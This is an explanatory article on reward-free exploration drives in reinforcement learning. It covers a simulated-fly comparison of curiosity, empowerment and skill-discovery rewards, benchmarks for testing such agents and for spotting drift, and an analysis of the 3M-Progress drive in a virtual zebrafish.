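In October 2026, Kutscher and colleagues compared 20 intrinsic drives in the same simulated fruit fly. Seven were forms of curiosity, three rewarded state entropy, and ten rewarded competence (four versions of empowerment and six kinds of skill discovery, including DIAYN). All agents had the same network design, learning algorithm and seven fixed movement primitives (forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop and groom).

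The virtual flies trained in small arenas with three odour sources and 12 to 50 obstacles, rearranged for each five-second episode. Each agent made 50 million decisions in total. The researchers then froze the policies and simulated the experiment in which real flies walked on a ball in darkness. They held the virtual fly's body in place above the ball and set its vision and smell to zero. Each policy did nine 30-minute runs, to match the nine real flies.

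Nine of the 20 drives failed this test outright. Three produced no turns, four produced only right turns and two produced only left turns. The reward for growing empowerment was the most extreme, with 134,808 right turns, or about 500 a minute, compared with about 14 turns a minute in real flies.

These failures may be partly due to the test itself, because the agents had trained with vision and smell but were tested with neither. A control agent trained with an extrinsic reward for finding an odour also turned only to the right on the ball, so an agent can behave one-sidedly in the dark even without an intrinsic reward.

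For the other drives, the researchers tried to predict whether each turn would go left or right from either neural activity or behaviour 15 to 8 seconds earlier. The neural activity came from the agent's network or, in real flies, the inferior posterior slope. The behaviour was the average forward and turning speed. The accuracies weight left and right turns equally, so guessing scores 50%. Turning bias is $\log(N_R / N_L)$, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to left turns in a run. The table gives its mean and standard deviation across runs.

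| Agent | Left turns | Right turns | Turning bias | Predicted from activity | Predicted from behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 0.17 ± 1.90 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | −0.37 ± 2.27 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 0.38 ± 1.46 (six runs) | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-Progress | 10,320 | 295 | −3.78 ± 0.96 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| CSF (skill discovery) | 1,830 | 280 | −1.84 ± 1.03 | 52.7% | 59.0% |
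| APT (state entropy) | 252 | 534 | 0.79 ± 0.27 | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 195 | 189 | −0.05 ± 0.34 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

DIAYN came closest to the flies overall. In both, activity predicted turns about 1.10 times as accurately as behaviour did. But DIAYN's turns were much more predictable than the flies' and less than half as frequent. High predictability alone means little. Behaviour predicted turns most accurately under a drive called MAX, at 92.2%, but that agent made 18,486 right turns and only four left.

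In real flies, the difference in activity between the two halves of the brain region follows turning speed, and the sum follows forward speed. A network has no left and right halves, so the researchers searched its activity for a pair of components with the same relationships. In the best pair for DIAYN, the correlations were 0.153 for turning and 0.413 for forward speed, compared with 0.191 and 0.429 in flies. The same search in the untrained network found only 0.021 and 0.113, so the search procedure alone doesn't explain the match.

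### Where the turning biases come from

DIAYN's clearest success is in the differences between runs. A bias of 1.90 in either direction means nearly seven turns one way for each turn the other. Two of the nine real flies went well beyond this. One made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, and another made 27 left and 543 right. The other seven had biases below 1 in either direction, so these two flies account for much of the spread. The DIAYN agent's bias varied about as widely between skills as the real flies' bias did between individuals. APT and the untrained networks had average biases fairly close to zero, like the flies, but their biases varied far too little.

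Training with the DIAYN reward must have contributed to the spread among DIAYN's nine runs. DIAYN held a single skill for each 30-minute run, so the runs normally sampled different skills, which could by itself make them differ. But CSF, another skill-discovery method, and the untrained DIAYN network also held one skill per run, and both varied much less than DIAYN.

But the comparison with other skill-discovery methods is less fair. VIC and VALOR drew a new skill every 5 seconds, and two versions of DADS did so every 10 seconds, so their skills couldn't produce a bias lasting half an hour. Nobody has run the DIAYN policy with frequent changes of skill, which would show how much of its match with the flies depends on holding one skill. Each drive also had only one training run, so some of the differences between drives may be due to chance.

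Holding a skill probably explains much of the 82.1% as well. The network receives the skill label at every step, and a left-turning skill makes a left turn likely at any time. The network's memory also reset at the start of every five-second training episode, so training never required it to carry information across the 8 to 15 seconds in question. A decoder given only raw sensory input about the agent's body, without the network's internal activity, still reached 79.1%. Kutscher and colleagues also suggest that the activity reflects an ongoing strategy more than a plan for a particular turn.

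The same caution applies to the real flies. The researchers pooled the turns of all nine flies before dividing them into training and test sets, so a decoder could do fairly well by recognising an individual and guessing its usual direction. Based on the published counts, always guessing each fly's more common direction would be correct for 33% of left turns and 90% of right turns, which averages 61%. The decoder for brain activity reached 66.5%, only slightly more. The team that recorded the flies attributed part of the directional bias to small asymmetries in how each fly sat on the ball, so some of it may not come from the flies themselves.

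Kutscher and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for the similarity. A fly's small brain may have room for only one exploratory strategy, but a population of flies with different strategies can still cover a wide range of situations. Each DIAYN skill would then correspond to an individual fly. This explanation fits the finding that genetically identical flies have different lasting biases, but it remains a hypothesis because the study did not test whether a varied population explores or survives better than a uniform one.

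### What was fixed in advance

DIAYN did this without any model of a fly's natural niche. Its discriminator started from scratch and learned only from the agent's own experience. So a self-generated drive can produce some animal-like structure without an ecological prior. But the study does not test whether such a prior would help, because its 20 drives did not include 3M-Progress, which compares the current world model with a frozen one.

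The agents had plenty of other fixed structure. Their seven primitives are a prior over behaviour, and the DIAYN agent also had a fixed, uniform distribution over 50 skills and a rule to keep one skill for a whole run. Together, the distribution and the rule make the learned habits something like separate individuals.

None of these priors is sufficient. All 20 drives had the same primitives, yet nine produced no turns or turned in only one direction. All six skill-discovery methods drew their skills from fixed distributions, including VIC, whose distribution the researchers fixed for this study. The reward therefore also matters. It is harder to say whether the priors are necessary, because the researchers did not train DIAYN without the primitives or with a learned distribution over skills.

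The study also doesn't measure drift. The researchers analysed only the final policy from each training run, so a skill that keeps turning left for 30 minutes is repeating a pattern within one frozen policy. To find out whether DIAYN keeps behaviour steady while it learns, they would need to save policies throughout training, run each one on the ball, and check whether a skill that turns left early in training still turns left at the end.

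## How are reward-free agents tested?

Designers can use the task score to check whether an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is improving. An agent driven by curiosity or skill discovery has no such score, and its intrinsic reward is a poor substitute because that reward can stay high while the agent watches static. Researchers therefore judge these agents by how well they do on later tasks, how much of the world they have seen and can predict, or how closely they resemble an animal.

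### Being ready for any task

The strict setting of *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent learns its reward function only after exploring, makes the later-task test exact. Suppose the world has $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the agent's final policy must come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible expected return. The paper's algorithm has four steps:

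1. For each state and time step, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and 0 otherwise.
2. An ordinary learner finds policies that earn this reward, which means policies that reach the state.
3. The agent collects data by picking one of these policies at random for each episode.
4. From the data, it estimates where each action leads, and it plans in this estimated world for whatever reward it receives.

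Some states are nearly unreachable whatever the agent does. The algorithm can neglect them because they can't add much to any policy's return.

For small $\epsilon$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is at most

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

With high probability, the same data then suffice for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. The paper proves that every algorithm needs at least about $H^2 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes in the worst case, while an agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about $H^2 S A/\epsilon^2$. In a world with 100 states, preparing for any task therefore takes roughly 100 times as much experience as learning one known task. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews later algorithms that handle long episodes better. One replaces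 the usual count bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $1/N$.

This guarantee is about the data, so it is little evidence of stability. During exploration, the agent follows a random mixture of policies, and it could stop moving after the last episode and still pass.

### Does more exploration help later?

The proof applies to worlds with a modest number of separate states. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*), which tests agents in simulated bodies. An agent trains for 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task with an extrinsic one. There are twelve tasks, four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a robot arm. The researchers compared eight drives under the same learning method, with ten random seeds (starting points for the program's random choices). The best drives reached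 40–70% of the score of an agent trained on the task itself for 2 million steps.

Laskin and colleagues also saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps of pretraining, and taught the tasks to every saved version. They expected the later versions to learn faster, but in 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining either didn't improve the results or made them worse. They considered this potentially the biggest drawback of the methods.

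That could be a sign of drift, but the test can't show what changed. The agents may have drifted into less useful behaviour, or their behaviour may have stayed the same while their networks became harder to retrain.

Several newer tests leave out parts of this procedure or add to it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes zero-shot methods, which face the new task without further training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) tests such methods on 16 tasks after they learn from a fixed set of exploratory data, so this doesn't measure how an agent explores. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) measures several things about one pretrained policy, including how well it explores, how it adapts with little experience, and whether it is a good starting point for longer training.

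In the 2021 benchmark, exploration and testing take place in the same environment. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, change the environment before the test. A person or program first explores a small grid world without rewards, with no time limit and the option to reset it at any time. They must then fill in a hidden part of a scene, spot when the world's rules change, or plan a route to a target arrangement. The benchmark has 43 worlds and 129 problems. In the original experiments, 517 people did much better than five leading AI models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how the people and models explored and updated their beliefs.

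In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent comparison of drives. They put 24 drives into Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. After each agent had explored without reward, the team tested how well its world model supported new tasks. Curiosity drives did best as a group, but no single drive was best everywhere. When agents received direct information about the body's joints, many drives matched agents trained on the task. In Craftax, a gathering and crafting game that agents saw as images, the best drive reached only 51% of the performance of task-trained agents.

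They then gave the Craftax agents 500,000 steps of practice at the task. The best agent scored 15.8. Its drive was Never Give Up (NGU), which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's whole life. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

Before the real practice, a policy could train inside the frozen world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates. In Craftax, increasing the updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved immediate performance but worsened later adaptation. Increasing them to 500,000 worsened adaptation further without improving immediate performance. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy specializes in the parts of the game that the model already represents well.

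For their main adaptation tests, the researchers keep the world model and the stored experience but replace the policy that will do the task. This is a good way to isolate what the agent learned about the world, but an agent could still score well after its exploratory behaviour had collapsed if it had already collected good data.

### Counting what the agent has seen and learned

A more direct approach is to measure exploration while it happens. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, wrote a program that generates worlds of rooms and corridors. Some rooms are easy to enter and hard to leave, some have exits to many distant places, and some move the agent at random. The researchers compared six intrinsic rewards in 135 kinds of world, using three measures of success:

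| Aim | What the researchers measured | Best single reward overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discover every state | Share of states not yet visited | Information gain |
| Learn an accurate model | Error in the estimated transition probabilities | Information gain |
| Keep visiting everywhere | Difference between actual visits and an even spread | Novelty |

The ranking also depended on the layout. Agents seeking novelty were among the best at discovering states when most of the states formed a single line, but among the worst when the paths branched often, because they sometimes chose a route to a rarely visited state over an action they had never tried. Agents seeking empowerment did poorly throughout. An agent that hasn't tried its actions in a place expects them to have random effects, so unfamiliar places seem to offer no control. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close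 to the best result for every aim and kind of world.

Gruaz and colleagues point out that an agent could explore everything once, then stay in one small region, and still score perfectly on discovery. Their third measure is meant to catch this, but it uses total visits, which don't record when each visit happened. An agent that spends 1,000 steps in the left half of a building and the next 1,000 in the right half can have the same totals as one that moves between the halves throughout.

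Results also depend on whether the researchers define the agent's states or the agent has to learn them. *From Curiosity to Competence* compared agents that received their exact position with Dreamer agents that had to learn a description of the world from images. The test world had slippery ice and lava that killed the agent. With exact positions, information gain led to the most thorough exploration, but the agent often slid into the lava while trying to learn the ice's random effects. Empowerment kept the agent at its starting point. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death.

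Learning from images changed the behavior the drives produced. The Dreamer agent that sought novelty moved back and forth among a few places because its internal description of them kept changing, which made them count as new. The one that sought information gain fixated on walls that moved at random. An experimenter who measured novelty with the agent's own description would have counted the first agent's repeat visits as discoveries. Experimenters should therefore measure coverage with something that doesn't change as the agent learns, such as its position on a map.

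### An alarm that may never ring

An accurate record of where an agent has been can leave out what it has learned. Viteri and colleagues illustrate this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play mode, it is not told, but the display stays on, showing colours that vary at random and digits that respond to the agent's buttons. The agent already knows how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in both modes.

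Inspection is a better experiment than playing. An agent that inspects can simulate the display with coin flips, so it misses nothing it could have learned by playing. If it plays instead, it can't infer the missing answer from any finite period of silence, because the alarm might still ring later. In the worst case, it can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time.

Several standard drives nevertheless favour play. The display offers a greater variety of observations, so one count bonus favours play whenever the scoring period is at least 64 steps. Two rewards for hard-to-predict observations favour play because the colours are random. Empowerment favours it because the buttons control the digit. A simple count of distinct observations would also rank the player as the better explorer.

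Information gain does better, since with any discount factor below 1 it favours inspection, which provides information sooner. But if the agent adds up its rewards forever without discounting, both choices yield an expected total of 2 bits, so it has no reason to inspect. This problem requires infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain is always higher for the better explorer when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability.

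Small changes to the formula can undo this. With two other rewards for changes in belief, the agent learned three unknown bits one at a time when it could have learned four at once, because several small changes earned more reward than a single large one. These results assume an agent that maximises its drive perfectly, but a real agent may learn useful things by accident during training.

### Comparing an agent with an animal

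Researchers can test a reward-free agent by comparing it with an animal, which doesn't require choosing a task or a measure of knowledge. Behavioural alignment is how closely the agent's behaviour matches the animal's, such as how often they turn or how long they rest. Researchers can also compare the agent's internal activity with brain recordings. They commonly fit a linear model that predicts the recordings from the activity of the agent's network, then test it on data that wasn't used for fitting.

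How accurate should these predictions be? No model should have to predict one mouse's brain better than another mouse's brain does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, make agreement between animals the standard. Their test compares two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{animals}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \ne j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}$$

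$X_i$ is a recording from animal $i$, $X_m$ is the corresponding one from the model, and $M$ measures how different two recordings are. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. The full test requires this for both behaviour and brain activity, because two systems can behave alike but work differently inside.

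The recordings also need a correction for noise. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.42 with a mouse's brain activity. If the recordings and the fitted predictions each have a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is $0.42/\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.7} = 0.6$. If another mouse's brain activity gives a corrected correlation of 0.63, the model is close to that ceiling, even though its uncorrected correlation was only 0.42.

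The statistical part is easy to pass when there are few animals. Three animals give only three pairwise distances to compare with the model's three. Even if all the model's distances are larger, a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the additional requirement about systematically larger distances is essential.

Spontaneous behaviour is also harder to compare than vision, because researchers can show two monkeys the same picture at the same moment, but two flies walking in the dark turn at different times. Kutscher and colleagues therefore lined up their recordings around each turn. Some of their drives came close to the flies' average turning bias but not to the variation among flies. Feather and colleagues suggest that a model meant to explain variation should vary between copies as much as animals do.

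Passing such a test would show that one version of an agent resembles the animals under the test conditions, but not that the agent would still resemble them after more training.

### How a test can miss drift

In a hypothetical example, three virtual fish differ only in their random seed, and real fish in the same water swim half of the time. The table shows how much of the time each virtual fish swims at four points in training, in an environment that never changes.

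| Fish | 1 million steps | 2 million | 3 million | 4 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Fish B and C drift a long way, but the average matches real fish at every point. A researcher who looked only at the average, or who trained only fish A, would conclude that the drive was stable. A researcher who tested only the final version of fish B would see that it mostly rests, but not that it used to swim most of the time.

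Within a single test, two fish that each swim 50% of the time can also differ in how often they switch between swimming and rest. In 30 minutes, a fish that alternates between 20 seconds of swimming and 20 seconds of rest switches 89 times, while one that swims for the first 15 minutes and rests for the other 15 switches once.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, with an additional reward for satisfying artificial needs. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs that differed only by random seed learned the task reliably. In a second task, some agents repeatedly performed an action that satisfied a need, but they did so only temporarily during training, so a test of the final policy would have missed it.

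### What a stability test should record

A test for drift needs saved versions of the agent from throughout training, and it should return each one to the same unchanged environment. Four kinds of record would cover the main meanings of "stable":

- The intrinsic reward that each version assigns to a fixed set of recorded experiences. If the scores change, the reward isn't stationary for those experiences. The recordings should include any visit counts or memories that the agent can observe.
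- The probability of each action after a fixed set of recorded histories. This shows whether the policy is still changing. For agents with memory, single observations aren't enough.
- The length and order of bouts of behaviour, as well as the total time spent on each. These show whether a pattern recurs.
- The accuracy of the world model and performance on later tasks. These show whether the behaviour has remained useful for learning.

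Some variation between tests is just chance, so each saved version should run several times. One simple measure of the change between versions $j$ and $k$ of the same agent is

$$D_{jk} = M(B_j, B_k) - \frac{M(B_j, B'_j) + M(B_k, B'_k)}{2}$$

where $B_j$ and $B'_j$ are records of two runs of version $j$, and $M$ measures the difference between records. For fish B, the share of time spent swimming differs by 0.8 between the first and last versions. If repeated runs of the same version differ by 0.05, the estimated change is 0.75. It counts as drift only if it lasts, so the test should continue over several later versions.

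Testers should run repeated visits both with learning switched off and with it on. If learning is off and the agent's short-term memory is cleared before each visit, any difference in its behavior between visits to an unchanged place comes from chance. With learning on, its behavior may also change because it remembers the place. This is not necessarily a fault, since the mice in the labyrinth also searched less efficiently later in the night. A fair test compares how much the agent changes with how much an animal changes over the same number of visits, where such data exist.

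A study that uses too few seeds can miss drift. If one training run in five drifts, a study with three seeds has a 51% chance of seeing no drift at all, and a study with ten seeds has an 11% chance. Studies should report the results of each run before averaging them. A study that attributes stable behaviour to a prior also needs matching runs without that prior.

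## How can a fixed model of the home environment anchor exploration?

A reward for learning progress fades because the old model keeps moving towards the new one. Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress (3M-Progress), the drive that Keller and colleagues designed for their virtual zebrafish, keeps the old model fixed. The agent first learns how water behaves in its home environment, then compares an unfamiliar environment with what it learned. In the final version of the study, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, the researchers describe the old model as a "fixed prior learned from an ecological niche".

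Keller and colleagues wanted a drive with two properties they see in animals. Animals don't stay fixated on random noise or on things they can't affect, and they respond consistently when they meet the same situation again. Keller and colleagues argue that ICM and RND lack the first property and that ensemble disagreement and learning progress have it, but that all four drives lack the second because the reward for any one way of behaving soon runs out.

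### From open water to a tank where swimming does nothing

The method has six steps:

1. The agent, a chain of six segments with a motor at each of its five joints, moves freely in simulated water. A world model learns to predict what it will observe next.
2. The researchers freeze this model, which becomes the ecological prior.
3. They move the agent to a copy of the open-loop experiment, where its head can't move and swimming has no effect on the drifting stripes.
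4. A second world model learns how this new place works.
5. At every step both models predict the next observation. The reward depends on how far apart the predictions are, compared with how far apart they have been recently.
6. PPO adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

The agent is reward-free only from the third step onwards. At home it earns a reward for regaining its position against an apparent current, and the researchers shaped that reward so that the agent rests once it is back in place. This meant the first model could be trained on both swimming and resting. A model trained only on swimming would predict poorly when the agent rested, making the later comparison unreliable during rest.

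At the seminar, Hadi asked what the home stage stands for in a real fish, because other research suggests that genes largely determine how zebrafish move. Keller replied that the drive needs a model of normal dynamics, which either development or evolution could supply. In *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the team works, Keller calls such fixed models "memory primitives", which an agent can refer back to later.

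### Measuring the mismatch

Each world model predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread of outcomes around a best guess $\mu$. The spread has the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in both models. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions for the same observation and action:

$$\epsilon_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\omega_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \,\|\, \omega_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\big] = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

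Here $\omega_{\text{old}}$ is the frozen home model and $\omega_{\text{new}}$ is the model still learning. Because the variances are equal, only the distance between the two models' best guesses matters. If $\sigma = 1$ and the guesses differ by 2 in one feature and agree in all the others, then $\epsilon = 4/2 = 2$.

In the tank, the mismatch depends on what the fish does. When it rests, both models predict that the stripes will keep drifting, as they would for a fish resting in a current, so $\epsilon$ is close to 0. When it swims, the home model predicts that the stripes will slide backwards, but the new model has learned to predict that they won't, so $\epsilon$ is large. Resting therefore counts as familiar physics and swimming as unfamiliar, even though the fish stays in the same place.

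The observation that actually follows doesn't appear in the formula. This is an important difference from curiosity about prediction errors.

### Why freezing keeps the signal alive

In γ-Progress, the old model follows the new one. Keller and colleagues instead train the old model in a different environment and never update it again.

Suppose the home model predicts that a stroke will shift the stripes by 1 unit, and the new model has correctly learned that the shift in the tank is 0. The squared gap between the predictions is 1. With a frozen home model it is still 1 after ten million further updates. If the old model instead followed the new one at the rate that Kim and colleagues chose for γ-Progress, the reward, which is the squared gap in this case, would fall from 1 to 0.25 after 1,386 updates and to less than 0.0001 after 10,000. (This assumes that predictions change in proportion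 to weights, which is only roughly true of a neural network.)

Further learning even improves the signal in 3M-Progress. While the new model is still poor, $\epsilon$ includes both its mistakes and the real difference between the tank and home water. As the mistakes shrink, $\epsilon$ reflects the real difference more closely. Keller and colleagues describe this as a rising signal-to-noise ratio and expect it to make behaviour more robust.

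But the reward no longer measures learning, despite the word "progress" in its name. An agent that already knows everything about the tank can still receive it, so the total reward is no longer limited.

### Rewarding change in both directions

If the reward were simply $\epsilon$, the best policy would be to swim at all times, because swimming produces the larger mismatch. Keller and colleagues therefore compare $\epsilon$ with a running average of its own past values:

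$$\hat{\epsilon}_t = (1-w)\,\hat{\epsilon}_{t-1} + w\,\epsilon_t, \qquad r_t = |\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t|$$

The weight $w$ sets how quickly the average follows new values. The average starts low if the fish has been resting. When the fish begins to swim, the mismatch jumps above the average and the reward is high. As swimming continues, the average rises and the reward falls. If the fish then stops, the mismatch drops below the average, and the reward is high again.

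According to Hadi, the team interprets the absolute value as a balance between "niche-seeking" and "niche-avoidance". The agent earns a reward both for returning to the physics it knows from home and for leaving it. Keller compares the frozen model to a compass, which is useful even to a traveller who doesn't want to go north. Hadi also sees a resemblance to active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense, but 3M-Progress also rewards increases in that mismatch.

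The absolute value is as important as the frozen model. Keller and colleagues write the reward more generally as $f(\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t)$ and note that, without the absolute value, the average would still stop the agent from dwelling on behaviour that produces a mismatch. It would not keep the agent exploring, however. Each reward would then be proportional to the fall in the average at that step, and the falls and rises cancel when we add them up:

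$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t) = \frac{1-w}{w}\,(\hat{\epsilon}_0 - \hat{\epsilon}_T)$$

With $w = 0.01$ and a mismatch that stays between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 99, however long the agent runs. Stopping would earn a reward, and starting again would bring an equal penalty. The same cancellation limits learning progress, and here it occurs even though the home model is frozen. Taking the absolute value prevents it by rewarding both changes.

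### What the reward favours

The incentives are easier to see in an idealised fish, with $\epsilon = 1$ when it swims, $\epsilon = 0$ when it rests, a new model that has finished learning, and $w = 0.01$. The numbers that follow are calculated from the formula, not measured in the zebrafish study.

After a long rest, the first step of swimming gives a reward of 0.99. The reward then shrinks by 1% per step, to 0.50 on the 69th step, 0.37 on the 100th and 0.05 on the 300th. Resting after a long swim gives the same rewards, so a fish that only swims or only rests eventually gets almost no reward.

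Now suppose the fish switches often and spends a share $p$ of its time swimming. The average stays close to $p$, so a step of swimming pays about $1-p$ and a step of rest pays about $p$. The mean reward per step is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 0.5, when the fish swims half the time. If it swam 90% of the time, the mean would be only 0.18.

Swimming also has a price in the simulations. In all their experiments Keller and colleagues subtract $\lambda \|a_t\|^2$ from the reward, where $a_t$ is the set of torques at the joints and $\lambda$ is a weight. They added this penalty so that agents would try being passive while they learned. If we replace it with a fixed cost $c$ for each step of swimming, the mean becomes $2p(1-p) - cp$, and the best share of swimming is

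$$p = \frac{2-c}{4}$$

With an effort penalty of 0.4, the fish should swim 40% of the time, and with a penalty of 1, it should swim 25% of the time. At 2 or above, it should never swim. The penalty can therefore reduce or eliminate swimming, but it doesn't cause the alternation between swimming and rest in this idealised case, because alternating is the best policy even without a penalty.

Keller and colleagues say that the shape of $f$ and the averaging weight determine both how the agent divides its time and how often it switches. In the idealised case, they only loosely determine how often it switches. The table gives the mean reward for a fish that alternates between equal bouts of swimming and rest, with no penalty for effort.

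| Length of each bout | Mean reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 step | 0.497 |
| 10 steps | 0.497 |
| 50 steps | 0.487 |
| 100 steps | 0.459 |
| 500 steps | 0.195 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.099 |

The reward favours alternation but doesn't fix its period. Very long bouts clearly earn less reward, but a fish that switches every 50 steps earns only 2% less than one that switches at every step. Squaring the difference instead of taking its absolute value doesn't help, since it scales every row of the table by the same factor.

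A regular rhythm would therefore have to come partly from something else. A real or simulated body takes time to start and stop, and the mismatch may lag behind the movement. The policy's memory may also make some rhythms easier to learn than others. Since PPO works from noisy estimates of return, a 2% difference may be too small to make every training run settle on the same rhythm. Training agents with several values of $w$ would show how much $w$ affects the rhythm. If the averaging sets the rhythm, dividing $w$ by ten should make bouts roughly ten times as long.

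### Which value gets the weight of 0.99?

The June 2025 preprint by Keller and colleagues prints the average as

$$\hat{\epsilon}_t = (1-\gamma)\,\hat{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \gamma\,\epsilon_t$$

with $\gamma = 0.99$. Read literally, this gives 99% of the weight to the newest value, so $w$ would be 0.99 and the average would follow the mismatch almost at once. After a long rest, the first step of swimming would pay 0.01 and the second 0.0001.

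That reading would also change which behaviour earns the most reward. The agent would be rewarded only for differing from what it did one step earlier, so flickering at every step would earn about 98 times as much as bouts of 100 steps. With $w = 0.01$, flickering earns only 8% more than those bouts.

The two weights in the preprint's printed equation appear to be swapped. Keller and colleagues describe the average as a leaky integrator that builds up over repeated failures and drains away during rest, which requires a long memory. The calculations here therefore give the old average a weight of 0.99 and the new value a weight of 0.01. The weights are worth checking first when reproducing the method, because the equation as printed leaves the agent with very little reward for sustained bouts of any kind.

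### A drive that needs contrast

The frozen model provides no reward by itself. If the new place works exactly like home, the new model's predictions come to match the old one's, $\epsilon$ falls to 0 for every action, and the reward disappears. The reward also disappears if the new place is equally strange whatever the agent does. With a constant mismatch of 1, the average mismatch rises to 1 and no action produces a reward.

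3M-Progress therefore keeps producing reward only where the agent can move between more and less familiar dynamics. The open-loop tank is an ideal setting because swimming and resting differ in how familiar their dynamics are. But an agent that stayed in its home environment would run out of reward much as a learning-progress agent does, so the drive can't explain why an animal would keep exploring a place where everything works as it expects.

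Noise can also provide the contrast. Suppose a variant of the random screen shows 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the home model expects any picture to stay as it is. The new model learns to predict the average, 0.5. The squared difference between the two predictions is 0.25 when the screen shows 0 or 1, and 0 when it shows 0.5. The running average of this mismatch settles near 0.17, but the mismatch keeps jumping above and below that value, so an agent that only watches the screen earns about 0.11 per step forever.

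This attraction is weaker than the one prediction error creates, because the idealised fish can earn up to 0.5 by alternating. It also depends on the home model, since if that model predicted the same outcome whatever the screen showed, the mismatch would be constant and the reward would fade. Still, 3M-Progress isn't immune to the noisy TV problem in general, and stripes that drift at a set speed don't test whether it is vulnerable.

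The drive also reduces each behaviour to one number, its mismatch. Behaviours with the same mismatch are interchangeable, so a fish gets no more reward for trying many kinds of stroke than for repeating one. Behaviours with an intermediate mismatch bring less reward. Suppose the idealised fish can also paddle gently, with a mismatch of 0.5. If it divides its time equally among swimming, paddling and resting, its mean reward is 0.33, compared with 0.5 if it never paddles.

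One number may be enough for a fish that either struggles or gives up. Kutscher and colleagues describe their fly study as extending beyond these two coarse states to a larger repertoire. A fly that used 3M-Progress with the same seven moves would have an incentive to alternate between the most and least familiar moves and neglect the rest, unless the differences between moves varied from place to place.

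### A running average inside the agent

The running average creates a problem for the policy because the agent's images and joint readings don't include it. When the stripes drift in the same way, the same stroke gets a reward of 0.99 if the average is 0 and about 0.5 if the average is 0.5. As with the visit counts of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, whether the reward is stationary depends on what we include in the situation. Once the new model has settled, the same observation, action and average always give the same reward, but the agent has to infer the average.

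It can do so because its network is recurrent. One part of the network, the core module, learns to predict how much reward is still to come. Keller and colleagues argue that accurate predictions require, in principle, two kinds of internal signal, and they match each with cells in the zebrafish brain:

| Part of the drive | What it does | Proposed counterpart in the fish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatch $\epsilon$ | Registers that a stroke did not have its usual effect | Noradrenaline neurons that respond to failed swims |
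| Running average $\hat{\epsilon}$ | Builds up over failed strokes and decays during rest | Astrocytes whose calcium rises with repeated failure |

On this view, the noradrenaline neurons could signal a failure only if the fish already had an expectation of what a successful stroke looks like, and that expectation is the biological prior. The time course of the average also fits this view. In the idealised case, the average rises from 0 to 0.63 during the first 100 steps of swimming, then decays when the fish rests. In Carnegie Mellon University's account, Aran Nayebi, one of the senior researchers, says the glia both compute the mismatch and suppress movement. The preprint separates these two jobs, which is closer to what biologists have found in the fish.

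The parallel is looser in what the running total does. In the fish, a high total stops swimming within the same episode, without any learning. In the agent, $\hat{\epsilon}$ only changes the reward, so the policy has to learn from many rewards that stopping earns more reward. After training, the policy must rely on whatever internal substitute for the average it has developed.

That substitute doesn't have to involve a comparison with home. In the open-loop tank, a mismatch occurs whenever the fish swims, so a network could predict its reward by keeping a running count of its own strokes. This count would rise and fall just like the astrocyte signal. To test for this, an experimenter could freeze the trained policy and let the agent's strokes move the stripes again. An agent that detects failed strokes should change its rhythm, while one that only counts strokes should keep stopping on schedule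 even though its swimming now works.

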